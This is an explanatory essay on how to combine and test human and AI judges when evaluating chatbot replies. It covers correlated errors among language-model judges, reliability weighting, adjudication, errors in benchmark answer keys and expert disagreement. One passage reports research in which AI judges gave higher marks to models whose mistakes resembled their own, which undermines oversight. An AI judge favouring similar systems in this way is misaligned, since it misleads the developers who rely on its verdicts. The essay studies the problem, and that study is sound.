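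Even when all the assumptions hold, adding judges makes up for lower individual accuracy only slowly. It takes a majority vote of nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

### Judges who repeat one another

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. If the five judges decide independently half the time and otherwise all repeat one source, which is itself right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 77% of cases. Adding judges helps little, because half the time they would all still repeat the same source. Even with a million judges, the majority would be right only 85% of the time.

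Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. Give each judge a 1 for an error and a 0 otherwise, and let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If one judge's error has variance *v*, the average over *n* judges has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average over *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

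In the example, *r* is 0.5, since the judges' errors are identical half the time and unrelated the other half. Five judges therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here, however large the panel is.

This number measures how much independent information the votes contain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Suppose three of the five judges always vote together and the other two are independent. Only three of the ten pairs have correlated errors, so the average *r* is 0.3 and the panel counts as about 2.3 judges, which looks better than 1.7. But those three judges are a majority, so the panel always follows them and is right only 70% of the time.

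### Whether followers count

Philosophers have similarly argued about how much the extra expert should matter to an outsider when experts split three to two.

Goldman uses Bayes's rule to argue against counting people who merely repeat a leader. Under this rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A dietitian who rejects 80% of dangerous replies and 20% of safe ones multiplies the odds that a reply is dangerous by 4 when she rejects it. If an equally good, independent dietitian also rejects it, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, or 16 in total. But if the second dietitian signs whatever the first has written, he would have signed her rejection whether or not the reply was dangerous, so the combined multiplier stays at 4. Goldman adds that this holds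 even when the follower isn't perfectly loyal. If he goes along with 80% of her rejections regardless of whether they are right, his signature still adds no evidence.

A second reviewer's signature on a rejection is evidence that the rejection is correct if he is more likely to sign correct rejections than mistaken ones. Suppose a dietitian reads the AI's reply before deciding whether to sign, and would sign 95% of his colleague's correct rejections but only 60% of her mistaken ones. His signature then multiplies the odds that her rejection is correct by about 1.6.

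Coady doubts that Goldman's principle always holds, and there is at least one good reason to agree. People often choose whom to follow. If a hundred dietitians have each looked into a researcher's record before deferring to her, their deference is some evidence that she is reliable, even if none of them has checked the claim at issue.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further and rejects the idea that dependent opinions count for nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give the other, but Chad copied from Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's agreement makes Beth's answer more credible if he double-checked it, or at least considered whether she was any good at logic. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds no credibility, but Lackey explains this by his having formed his belief irrationally, so she needs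 no further rule about dependence.

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, while Dawn goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions have all applied the same method. In Barnett's view, an opinion adds nothing for someone who could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions they already knew.

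That seems right, and it leaves room for part of Lackey's point, since Chad's agreement isn't fully predictable if he might have caught a mistake.

 

Panels of language models are more like the chicken case than the exam. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may have learned the same method with the same weak points, even though no model is shown another's verdict.

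When judges may be copying, some dissent can make the majority's verdict more trustworthy. Finnur Dellsén (2018) has argued that disagreement among experts can give outsiders a reason to trust them where they do agree. If replies are equally likely to be good or bad, a unanimous verdict from the five judges who repeat one source half the time is right about 74% of the time, because it probably came from the shared source. A four-to-one verdict is right about 93% of the time, because the dissent shows that the judges weren't all repeating that source. Among judges known to be independent, dissent has no such benefit, and a unanimous verdict is right almost 99% of the time.

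### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several AI judges in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

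Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

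The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people disagree about many of the sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

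Making the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing one model per company didn't help either, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped even more among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies 91–93% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time. This panel's majority was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point more than its average member.

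Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors more independent, but this may not make up for their lower accuracy. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five of the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies still did better, at 93.3%. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

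Shared errors can also make a comparison between two chatbots look more conclusive than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, they produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of their data. They found a statistically significant winner in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each pair once, which is the safer method.

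A panel of similar models may also favour systems that resemble its members. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Leaving a company's own model off the panel is therefore not enough to make it neutral.

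### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote gives a judge who is right 90% of the time the same weight as one who is right 60% of the time. If the judges are independent and their reliability is known, it is better to multiply the odds of the judges on each side and compare the results. A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, one who is right 80% of the time 4 to 1, and one who is right 60% of the time 1.5 to 1. If the first judge calls a reply faulty and the other two call it fine, the odds that it is faulty are 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 9 to 6, so the first judge's verdict prevails over the majority's.

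The developer can estimate these odds by testing her judges on replies with known faults. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene (1979) found a way to estimate them without known answers, using only the pattern of agreement among the judges. Their method starts with the majority verdicts as a provisional answer key and scores each judge against it. It then recalculates the key, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

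A simplified case shows why this can work. Three judges, A, B and C, accept or reject a large number of replies. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Define a judge's edge as 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If the errors are independent, and each judge is equally reliable on good and bad replies, then twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two judges' edges:

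- A × B = 0.48
- A × C = 0.16
- B × C = 0.12

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. B comes out at 80% and C at 60%. Nobody has looked at an answer key. (Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree equally often, so one has to assume that they are mostly better than guessing.)

The full Dawid–Skene method estimates a table for each judge of how often that judge gives each verdict for each true answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judges are independent once the true answer is fixed. If they aren't, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose judges A and B make the same errors and are right 80% of the time, while C is independent and right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 74% of replies. The same arithmetic then gives an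 estimated accuracy of 100% for A and B and only 74% for C, even though C is the most accurate judge.

Results with AI models vary, as expected. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority. At best, on another dataset, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. Weights based on known answers did hardly any better. Kohli attributes this to the judges' correlated errors, but the judges were also similar in accuracy (64% to 72% on the main dataset), which left little for weights to correct.

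Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, had more success with nine small models chosen to differ in size, subject and origin. The models answered 1,560 questions, and the weights came from agreement alone. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, 2 percentage points more than the best single model and about as often as with weights fitted to known answers. Weighting accounted for 5.5 points of the improvement over a plain majority, and using how strongly each model favoured its answer contributed more.

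Dawid–Skene also works less well with few outputs. On a five-point scale, its table has 25 cells per judge, and a few dozen outputs leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a method that needs only five numbers per judge and compares it with others on news summaries that experts had rated. With 1,600 summaries, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.556 for Ahn's method, 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, it was 0.550 for Ahn's method, but Dawid–Skene fell to 0.529, close to the plain average's 0.526.

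Ahn also found that weighting helped most when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. A developer can calculate how much each judge agrees with the rest before paying for any expert labels. But judges may agree because they are accurate or only because they are alike, so she still needs some items with known answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes only a minority of judges know the right answer, and past scores can't be used to identify them. Drazen Prelec and colleagues (2017) proposed asking every judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the others will vote. The method picks the verdict that is more popular than the judges predicted.

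Suppose an AI reply recommends a herbal supplement that has a little-known danger for people on a certain diabetes drug. Of 100 dietitians, 65 call the reply safe and expect 10% of their colleagues to call it unsafe. The other 35 know about the danger but also know that few people have heard of it, so they expect only 20% to call the reply unsafe. The average prediction for "unsafe" is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 20% = 13.5%. The actual share is 35%, which makes "unsafe" surprisingly popular, so it is chosen as the verdict even though most of the dietitians voted "safe".

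This works because the informed judges can predict how the uninformed majority will vote, while the majority doesn't anticipate the minority's votes. It would work badly if the 35 dietitians held a fashionable but false belief about the supplement that their colleagues had not heard of, since the votes and predictions could be the same. The method also needs enough judges for the percentages to be meaningful, so a panel of three is too small.

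### Tie-breakers and single experts

The developer's plan of calling a third dietitian only when two disagree can also be used with AI judges. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested it with models that had reference answers. On one set of answers, kappa with the majority of three human judges was 0.91 for the combined verdicts and between 0.73 and 0.88 for the three models individually. The method costs less than always calling all three judges, and with yes-or-no verdicts it always gives the same result as their majority, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

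Like majority voting, adjudication works less well when the judges' errors are correlated, but the problem is harder to notice. If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of outputs and are both wrong on 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 9% and are both wrong on 5.5%. The developer pays for half as many tie-breaks and may think the judges have improved, but more than five times as many errors go unreviewed.

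A small company may do better with a single judge. The AI Evals FAQ's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one specialist as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, who can consult others but sets the standard herself. This is practical advice with no experiment behind it, but a judge who is much better than the others available can be more accurate than a majority vote. A single judge also produces consistent verdicts, which a team needs to tell whether a change to the chatbot improved it.

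The drawback of relying on one expert is that her blind spots affect every verdict and can't be detected from the data. The FAQ suggests that a company needing five experts to judge one interaction may have too broad a product. But a reply on diabetes and kidney disease can need both a dietitian and a kidney specialist because the patient has both illnesses.

### Letting the judges talk

Voting combines judges' verdicts but discards their reasons. In adjudication by discussion, the judges hear each other's reasons and can change their minds, so the same judges can produce a different answer key than they would by voting.

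Krause and colleagues (2018) compared majority vote with discussion among specialists for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from photographs of the eye. The two methods gave different reference standards, so an AI system could have graded the same photograph correctly by one and incorrectly by the other. The study is from an earlier generation of AI, but evaluators still have to choose between these methods. First Proof's referees could question each other, while Badshah and Sajjad's third judge is not told why the first two disagreed.

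Discussion has a clear advantage over voting when one judge notices something that the others can check once she points it out. If one specialist sees a tiny bleed in a photograph and two miss it, she loses the vote, but in a discussion she can show them where to look. Similarly, a referee who finds a false step in a long proof can show it to the other referees.

When one judge gives a reason the others can't check, they have to decide whether to trust her, and they may defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. If two of three judges defer to the third, their unanimous verdict is worth no more than the third judge's alone. Discussion also can't remove a disagreement between judges who want different things from a reply, and a developer who insists on consensus in such a case will get a verdict that some of the judges don't believe.

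## Testing the judges and their answer keys

A panel that reaches a verdict by vote or discussion can still be wrong, and the developer of the diabetes chatbot needs to know how often. She can test her judges on replies with faults she already knows about, replies in which she has planted errors, and replies they have judged before. She can also compare their verdicts with what later happens to patients.

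### Known answers, planted errors, repeats and outcomes

A judge who approves everything can score well if most of the old replies are sound, so the developer should count separately how many faulty replies a dietitian catches and how many sound ones she rejects. Measuring her catch rate precisely takes more faulty replies than a chatbot normally produces. If she catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%.

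The developer can make faulty replies herself by changing 30 grams of carbohydrate to 300 or deleting a warning. She then knows the right verdict without trusting another expert. Programmers use the same method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. Suppose the dietitian finds 16 of 20 planted errors and also reports 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, she has found about 80% of them, so there are about 15 in all and three are still undiscovered. But genuine errors may well be harder to find. The gaps that First Proof's referees found in AI proofs were much less obvious than an extra zero.

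Showing a judge the same reply twice tests her consistency. If she reverses herself on 20 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts, one of her two verdicts on each of those replies was wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts were errors. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by a point and 25% went down by one. These percentages only hint at how much experts waver, because the paper doesn't give the number of scores and there may have been as few as eight. Repeat scoring also can't detect errors that a judge makes both times, so even a perfectly consistent judge could always be wrong.

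Outcomes are the best test where they exist, but they cover only some cases, like biopsies in cancer screening. If the dietitian wrongly rejects a good reply, nobody follows its advice, so no outcome reveals her mistake.

### What disagreement proves

The developer can learn something about her judges even without a single known answer. If two of them split on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items, one of the two must be wrong on each of the 20. They have made at least 20 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 90% right. In general,

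first judge's errors + second judge's errors = splits + 2 × (items both got wrong)

The developer can count the items on which the judges disagree, but not the items both got wrong. If the judges agree on all 100 items, each may have made anywhere from zero to 100 errors.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement. He asks which combinations of scores are possible, given how the judges voted, and rules out the rest. For example, a judge labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". If the correct labels are seven a's and three b's, and the judge got only one b right, then the other five items he called "b" must be a's. He can therefore have labelled only two a's correctly, so a claim that he got three right is false, whatever the items were about. Before anyone sees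 the judge's labels, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of a's in the answer key and the numbers of a's and b's he labelled correctly. Knowing that he gave four a's and six b's leaves 35.

This kind of reasoning can reveal that a judge is failing. Suppose the developer requires each of her two AI judges to be right at least 80% of the time. One accepts 90 of 100 replies and the other accepts 40, so they disagree on at least 50. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 50 errors between them, whereas two judges who met the standard would make at most 40. The developer can tell without reading any replies that at least one judge has failed, though not which one.

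Corrada-Emmanuel tries his alarms on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two chatbot replies or declare a tie. On 25 pairs, the benchmark's creators chose the first reply five times and the second ten times, and declared ten ties. GPT-4 chose the first reply four times and the second 18 times, and declared three ties. These totals imply that they differed on at least eight pairs, so at least one of them was right on no more than 21. Measured against the verdicts of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties. An alarm that uses only logic will miss many bad judges, but it goes off only when there is certainly a fault.

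Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges' errors are independent, but Kohli found that AI judges' errors overlap heavily. High agreement does show that the judges are applying the same standard, which is worth knowing before asking whether that standard is the right one.

The bound also assumes that each item has one correct verdict. Human judges agreed on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so the average judge could be right on at most 90% of them if one reply were always better. But some pairs may be a matter of taste, and disagreeing on those is not an error.

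### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

A test with known answers is only as reliable as those answers, and experts who write answer keys make mistakes. Some of the best-known AI benchmarks turned out to contain many errors.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited its text-only chemistry and biology questions in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence against the official answers, and human experts then checked a sample of 150 questions. They concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers did their own review, which put the figure at about 18% for such questions, and began revising the exam. Audits also rely on expert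 judgment, so their results can differ.

The way the exam's makers selected questions may partly explain this. They kept only those that leading AI models had failed, and a model "fails" a question whenever its answer differs from the key. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model gets 80% of the sound ones right. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps the other 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because the model's answers don't match the wrong answers in the key. The filter has therefore raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

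Software benchmarks have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system has to fix bugs in real programs, and the answer key is a set of automatic tests that decides whether it succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having professional developers screen an earlier version for this kind of flaw.

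Mathematics benchmarks can also contain many errors. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A program marks FrontierMath answers by comparing them with a key supplied by a person, rather than by checking the mathematics directly.

AI models therefore helped with some of these audits, either by searching for contrary evidence or by failing problems that people then checked. Starting with the models' failures is efficient, but it misses mistakes that the models share with the answer key. If a textbook error appears in both, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks the question.

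Errors in an answer key do more harm as systems improve. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and that no system gives the same wrong answer as the key. A system that is right 60% of the time gets marked wrong on 43% of questions, and only 7% of those marks are unfair. A system that is right 98% of the time gets marked wrong on 6.9% of questions, and 71% of those marks are unfair. So a developer who studies the remaining failures of a very good system will mostly be studying errors in the key.

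### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

An audit of this kind makes sense if there is a correct answer to check the key against. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that for much of mental health care there isn't one. They had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales, they separately rated eight qualities of each reply from one to five.

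The three psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every quality they rated. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or random error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values under 0.40 count as poor. Averaging their ratings raised the overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525, which counts as only fair. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

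The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clear a reply was about the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters use different parts of the scale. If one judge gives every reply a four and another gives every reply a two, alpha is close to −1, though neither has ranked any reply above another. The psychiatrists' scores showed a similar pattern, with one giving a two to 332 of the 360 replies and another averaging 3.8.

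Interviews explained the difference. The strict psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeking help. More generally, the strict psychiatrist cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, the lenient one about avoiding direct harm, and the third about whether the user would feel encouraged to get help. The third pointed out that a safe reply could be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again.

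Jafari and colleagues think adjudication can't resolve this disagreement, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and any further agreement after a longer session might only have reflected their willingness to conform. They also understood the scales, so agreeing would have required someone to give up a defensible view of good care. Finally, one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas adjudication assumes that discussion can uncover a right answer.

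The argument is convincing about values but goes too far if it covers everything the psychiatrists disagreed about. The rating for boundaries combined two questions: whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check by reading it, and whether it ought to. Asking them separately would have removed much of the disagreement about the first and made clear what raters disagreed about on the second. It's also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement was noise. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how consistent their own ratings were, and judging by Lin's experts, they may not always have agreed with themselves. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that this kind of disagreement happens but gives little evidence of how common it is.

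Averaging the ratings is a bad solution because a two and a four become a three, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and keeping the ratings separate by approach. They also suggest flagging cases with strong disagreement for human attention, which seems wise when the subject is suicide.

Lin and colleagues tested whether experts' written criteria could help a language model imitate how they score proposals. They adjusted the model to match each of nine experts. For seven of the nine, the imitation was less accurate when they used the expert's criteria and professional background than when they used the background alone. The model was small and dates from 2024, so the model's limitations may partly explain the result. But experts may also be unable to say everything that goes into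 their scores.

### Fact-checkers who draw the line in different places

Disagreement about facts can have an ordinary cause even when it looks like a conflict of values. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, made by the company Forum AI, of AI answers about politics and current events. Experts with fact-checking experience judged whether individual claims from those answers were true or false. They could consult outside sources and were told to mark a claim false only if there was clear evidence against it. On the final test set, their agreement, measured by alpha, was just 0.39.

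Because the experts recorded their reasons, Wilde and colleagues could see that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts who know the same facts about which governments have said so can still disagree about whether that counts as "most".

The experts agreed much better on questions that sound more subjective. Alpha was 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.83 for what type of source it cited. The experts used a flowchart to judge neutrality. For source type, rewriting the guidelines had raised agreement on an earlier set from 0.74 to 0.82. Clear rules can therefore produce agreement even on a contested subject, but they do so by settling the contested part in advance. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable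 people could object to the boundaries their rules set.

A senior expert made the final decision on claims that divided the fact-checkers. This is a sensible way to get a usable key, since the dispute was about a threshold and somebody has to set one. But the key then reflects one person's strictness, and another competent fact-checker might have produced different scores.

A judge's strictness matters because long answers contain many claims. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false, a flawless answer with 17 claims has a 29% chance of failing. The AI judge that Forum AI built for this task tended to reject too many claims. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that it had called false and the experts had called true, they found that the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of cases. One such claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's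 missile programme had expired, when some remained. An AI judge can therefore help to correct an expert answer key, provided that people check its objections.

Another reason to be cautious about the rankings is that the judge of factual claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested. GPT-5.5 ranked as the most factual, with 91% of its answers judged free of false claims, against 75% for the next best model. It may deserve that rank, but a model is unlikely to catch its own misconceptions.

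### When the experts barely agree on the answer

Some answer keys record the view of only a slim majority. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that such keys make good and bad judges look alike, and they explain why with a simple coin example.

Suppose the answer key records the experts' majority answer, and a share *p* of experts would give that answer on each item. Another expert from the same group then matches the key with probability *p*. If nine in ten experts agree, she can expect to score 90%, while choosing yes or no by a coin toss would score 50% on average. If only six in ten agree, she can expect 60%, so her lead over the coin toss shrinks from 40 points to 10 even though her skill hasn't changed. On 100 items with six-in-ten agreement, her chance of scoring 80% or more is about one in 60,000.

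Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays. They used the majority verdict of five radiologists as the answer key and compared three other radiologists with it. These three matched the key about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous. That fell to 63%, close to the predicted 60%, when the five split three to two.

One task was to spot medical devices, such as tubes, in the image. It was scored with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the devices and raises few false alarms. On the images where the five radiologists had agreed unanimously, the other three radiologists scored 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the images where the five had disagreed, the other three fell to 0.72, while the models scored about 0.76. Someone who looked only at the disputed images would conclude that AI had overtaken radiologists. Earlier studies that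 did not separate the two kinds of image had reported scores of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists, and called this expert-level performance.

The remedy is to report separate scores for items the experts agreed on and items they didn't. This is impossible if the key has only one label per item, which is another reason to keep every judge's verdict. Asking a senior expert to decide doesn't remove the uncertainty, because another senior expert might have decided differently. The coin model defines the majority as correct, so it can't distinguish a system that is worse than the experts from one that has noticed something they all missed.

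A competent judge can also look unreliable when faults are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chatbot replies are dangerous, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous replies and 90% of the safe ones. She catches nine of the ten dangerous replies but also flags 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 replies she flags are dangerous, or about 8%, and a developer who looked at that number alone might dismiss her.

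### Forcing judges to choose one answer

We have assumed so far that each judge has one opinion about each item, but a judge may find two answers reasonable, for example because a comment is insulting on one reading and harmless on another. If the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", she has to pick one, and her answer won't show that she found both reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge. Imagine 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could be read either way. People who have to pick one label call the 40 "not toxic". One AI judge does the same and agrees with the people on all 100. A second gets the clear ones right but calls the 40 "toxic", so it agrees on only 60 and looks far worse. But if a children's website wants to remove anything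 that could reasonably be read as toxic, the second judge makes the right decision on every comment, while the first leaves up 40 that should be removed.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last when the judges were scored against the answers people gave when forced to pick one. When the scoring allowed for comments with more than one reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well. The researchers didn't know which answers people would have accepted as reasonable, so they tried a range of assumptions, and the size of the reversal depends on which assumption is used. The models are now old, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on them, because the same forced answers are compatible with many different sets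 of acceptable answers.

The easiest solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell judges exactly when to use it. Otherwise, the developer can let judges tick every answer they find reasonable. If she already has a large set of forced-choice answers, she can recover most of the lost information by collecting both forced-choice and tick-all answers on about 100 items.

### How reliable AI judges are now

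Current AI judges are very accurate at simple marking when they can see a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, along with the official answers. The models judged whether each answer was correct, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Telling them to reason less made no difference.

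Two things make this figure less impressive. Deciding whether an answer matches the official one is much easier than deciding whether it is true, and if the official answer is wrong, a good marker will reject the right one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the AI judges' majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 set-ups they tested agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 answers. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore have counted as correct.

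The other 47 answers were resolved by hand. On these, replacing one judge model with another changed 36.5% of the verdicts. Judges with similar accuracy also made opposite kinds of mistake. On answers where nearly all the set-ups agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong approval, and every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. The answers came from another Gemini model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured them.

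Even the wording of the instructions changed how lenient the judges were. With short instructions, 81% of their errors were wrong approvals, compared with 52% with long, detailed instructions. If 3.5% of all verdicts are wrong in both cases, the short instructions inflate a system's score by about 2.2 percentage points and the long ones by about 0.2. Neighbouring systems on a leaderboard are often only two points apart, so a developer who changes the instructions between two tests could easily report an improvement when the system hasn't improved.

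Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and compared the models' ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Most came close, with an average deviation of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. But for toxicity, changing the scale alone could shift a judge's ratings by up to 0.93 points, and no model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models under four combinations of scale and instructions and ninth under two others. Combining three models reduced the average deviation by more than a third.

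Most AI judges are not checked against people this thoroughly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent analysis of text generation research, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using an AI judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that agreement with human ratings proves little if the ratings are unsound or if the AI judge was answering a different question. Their example is SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of news summaries. The people who rated fluency compared five summaries side by side and scored them from one to five. Researchers who later used these ratings to validate AI judges had the judges score one summary at a time, or compare two, on scales such as one to three or one to a hundred. One set of instructions defined fluency in its own way, one gave no definition,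 and one confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. A high correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings would be hard to interpret, since the judge and the people may both have been responding to something else, such as length.

Planting errors avoids this difficulty. If the developer deletes the warning about diabetes drugs from 50 good replies, she knows the edited versions are worse than the originals by any definition of quality. An AI judge that scores them just as highly has failed the test, even if it agrees with all her human raters.

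## When the judges know less than the system

The dietitians on the developer's panel have so far known more about diabetes than her chatbot. If the chatbot keeps improving, it may eventually be right more often than they are. A small calculation shows how that would change the meaning of their verdicts.

### A system right 95% of the time and a judge right 80%

An AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain diet is safe with a certain drug, and gets 950 right. A dietitian answers the same questions and gets 800 right. Their errors are independent.

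| | Dietitian right | Dietitian wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With no answer key, the developer marks the system's answers against the dietitian's. The two agree on 770 of the 1,000 questions, including ten that both get wrong, so a system that is right 95% of the time scores 77%. A perfect system would score only 80%, because it would disagree with all 200 of the dietitian's mistakes. To score 100%, a system would have to copy those mistakes, and it would then be right only 80% of the time.

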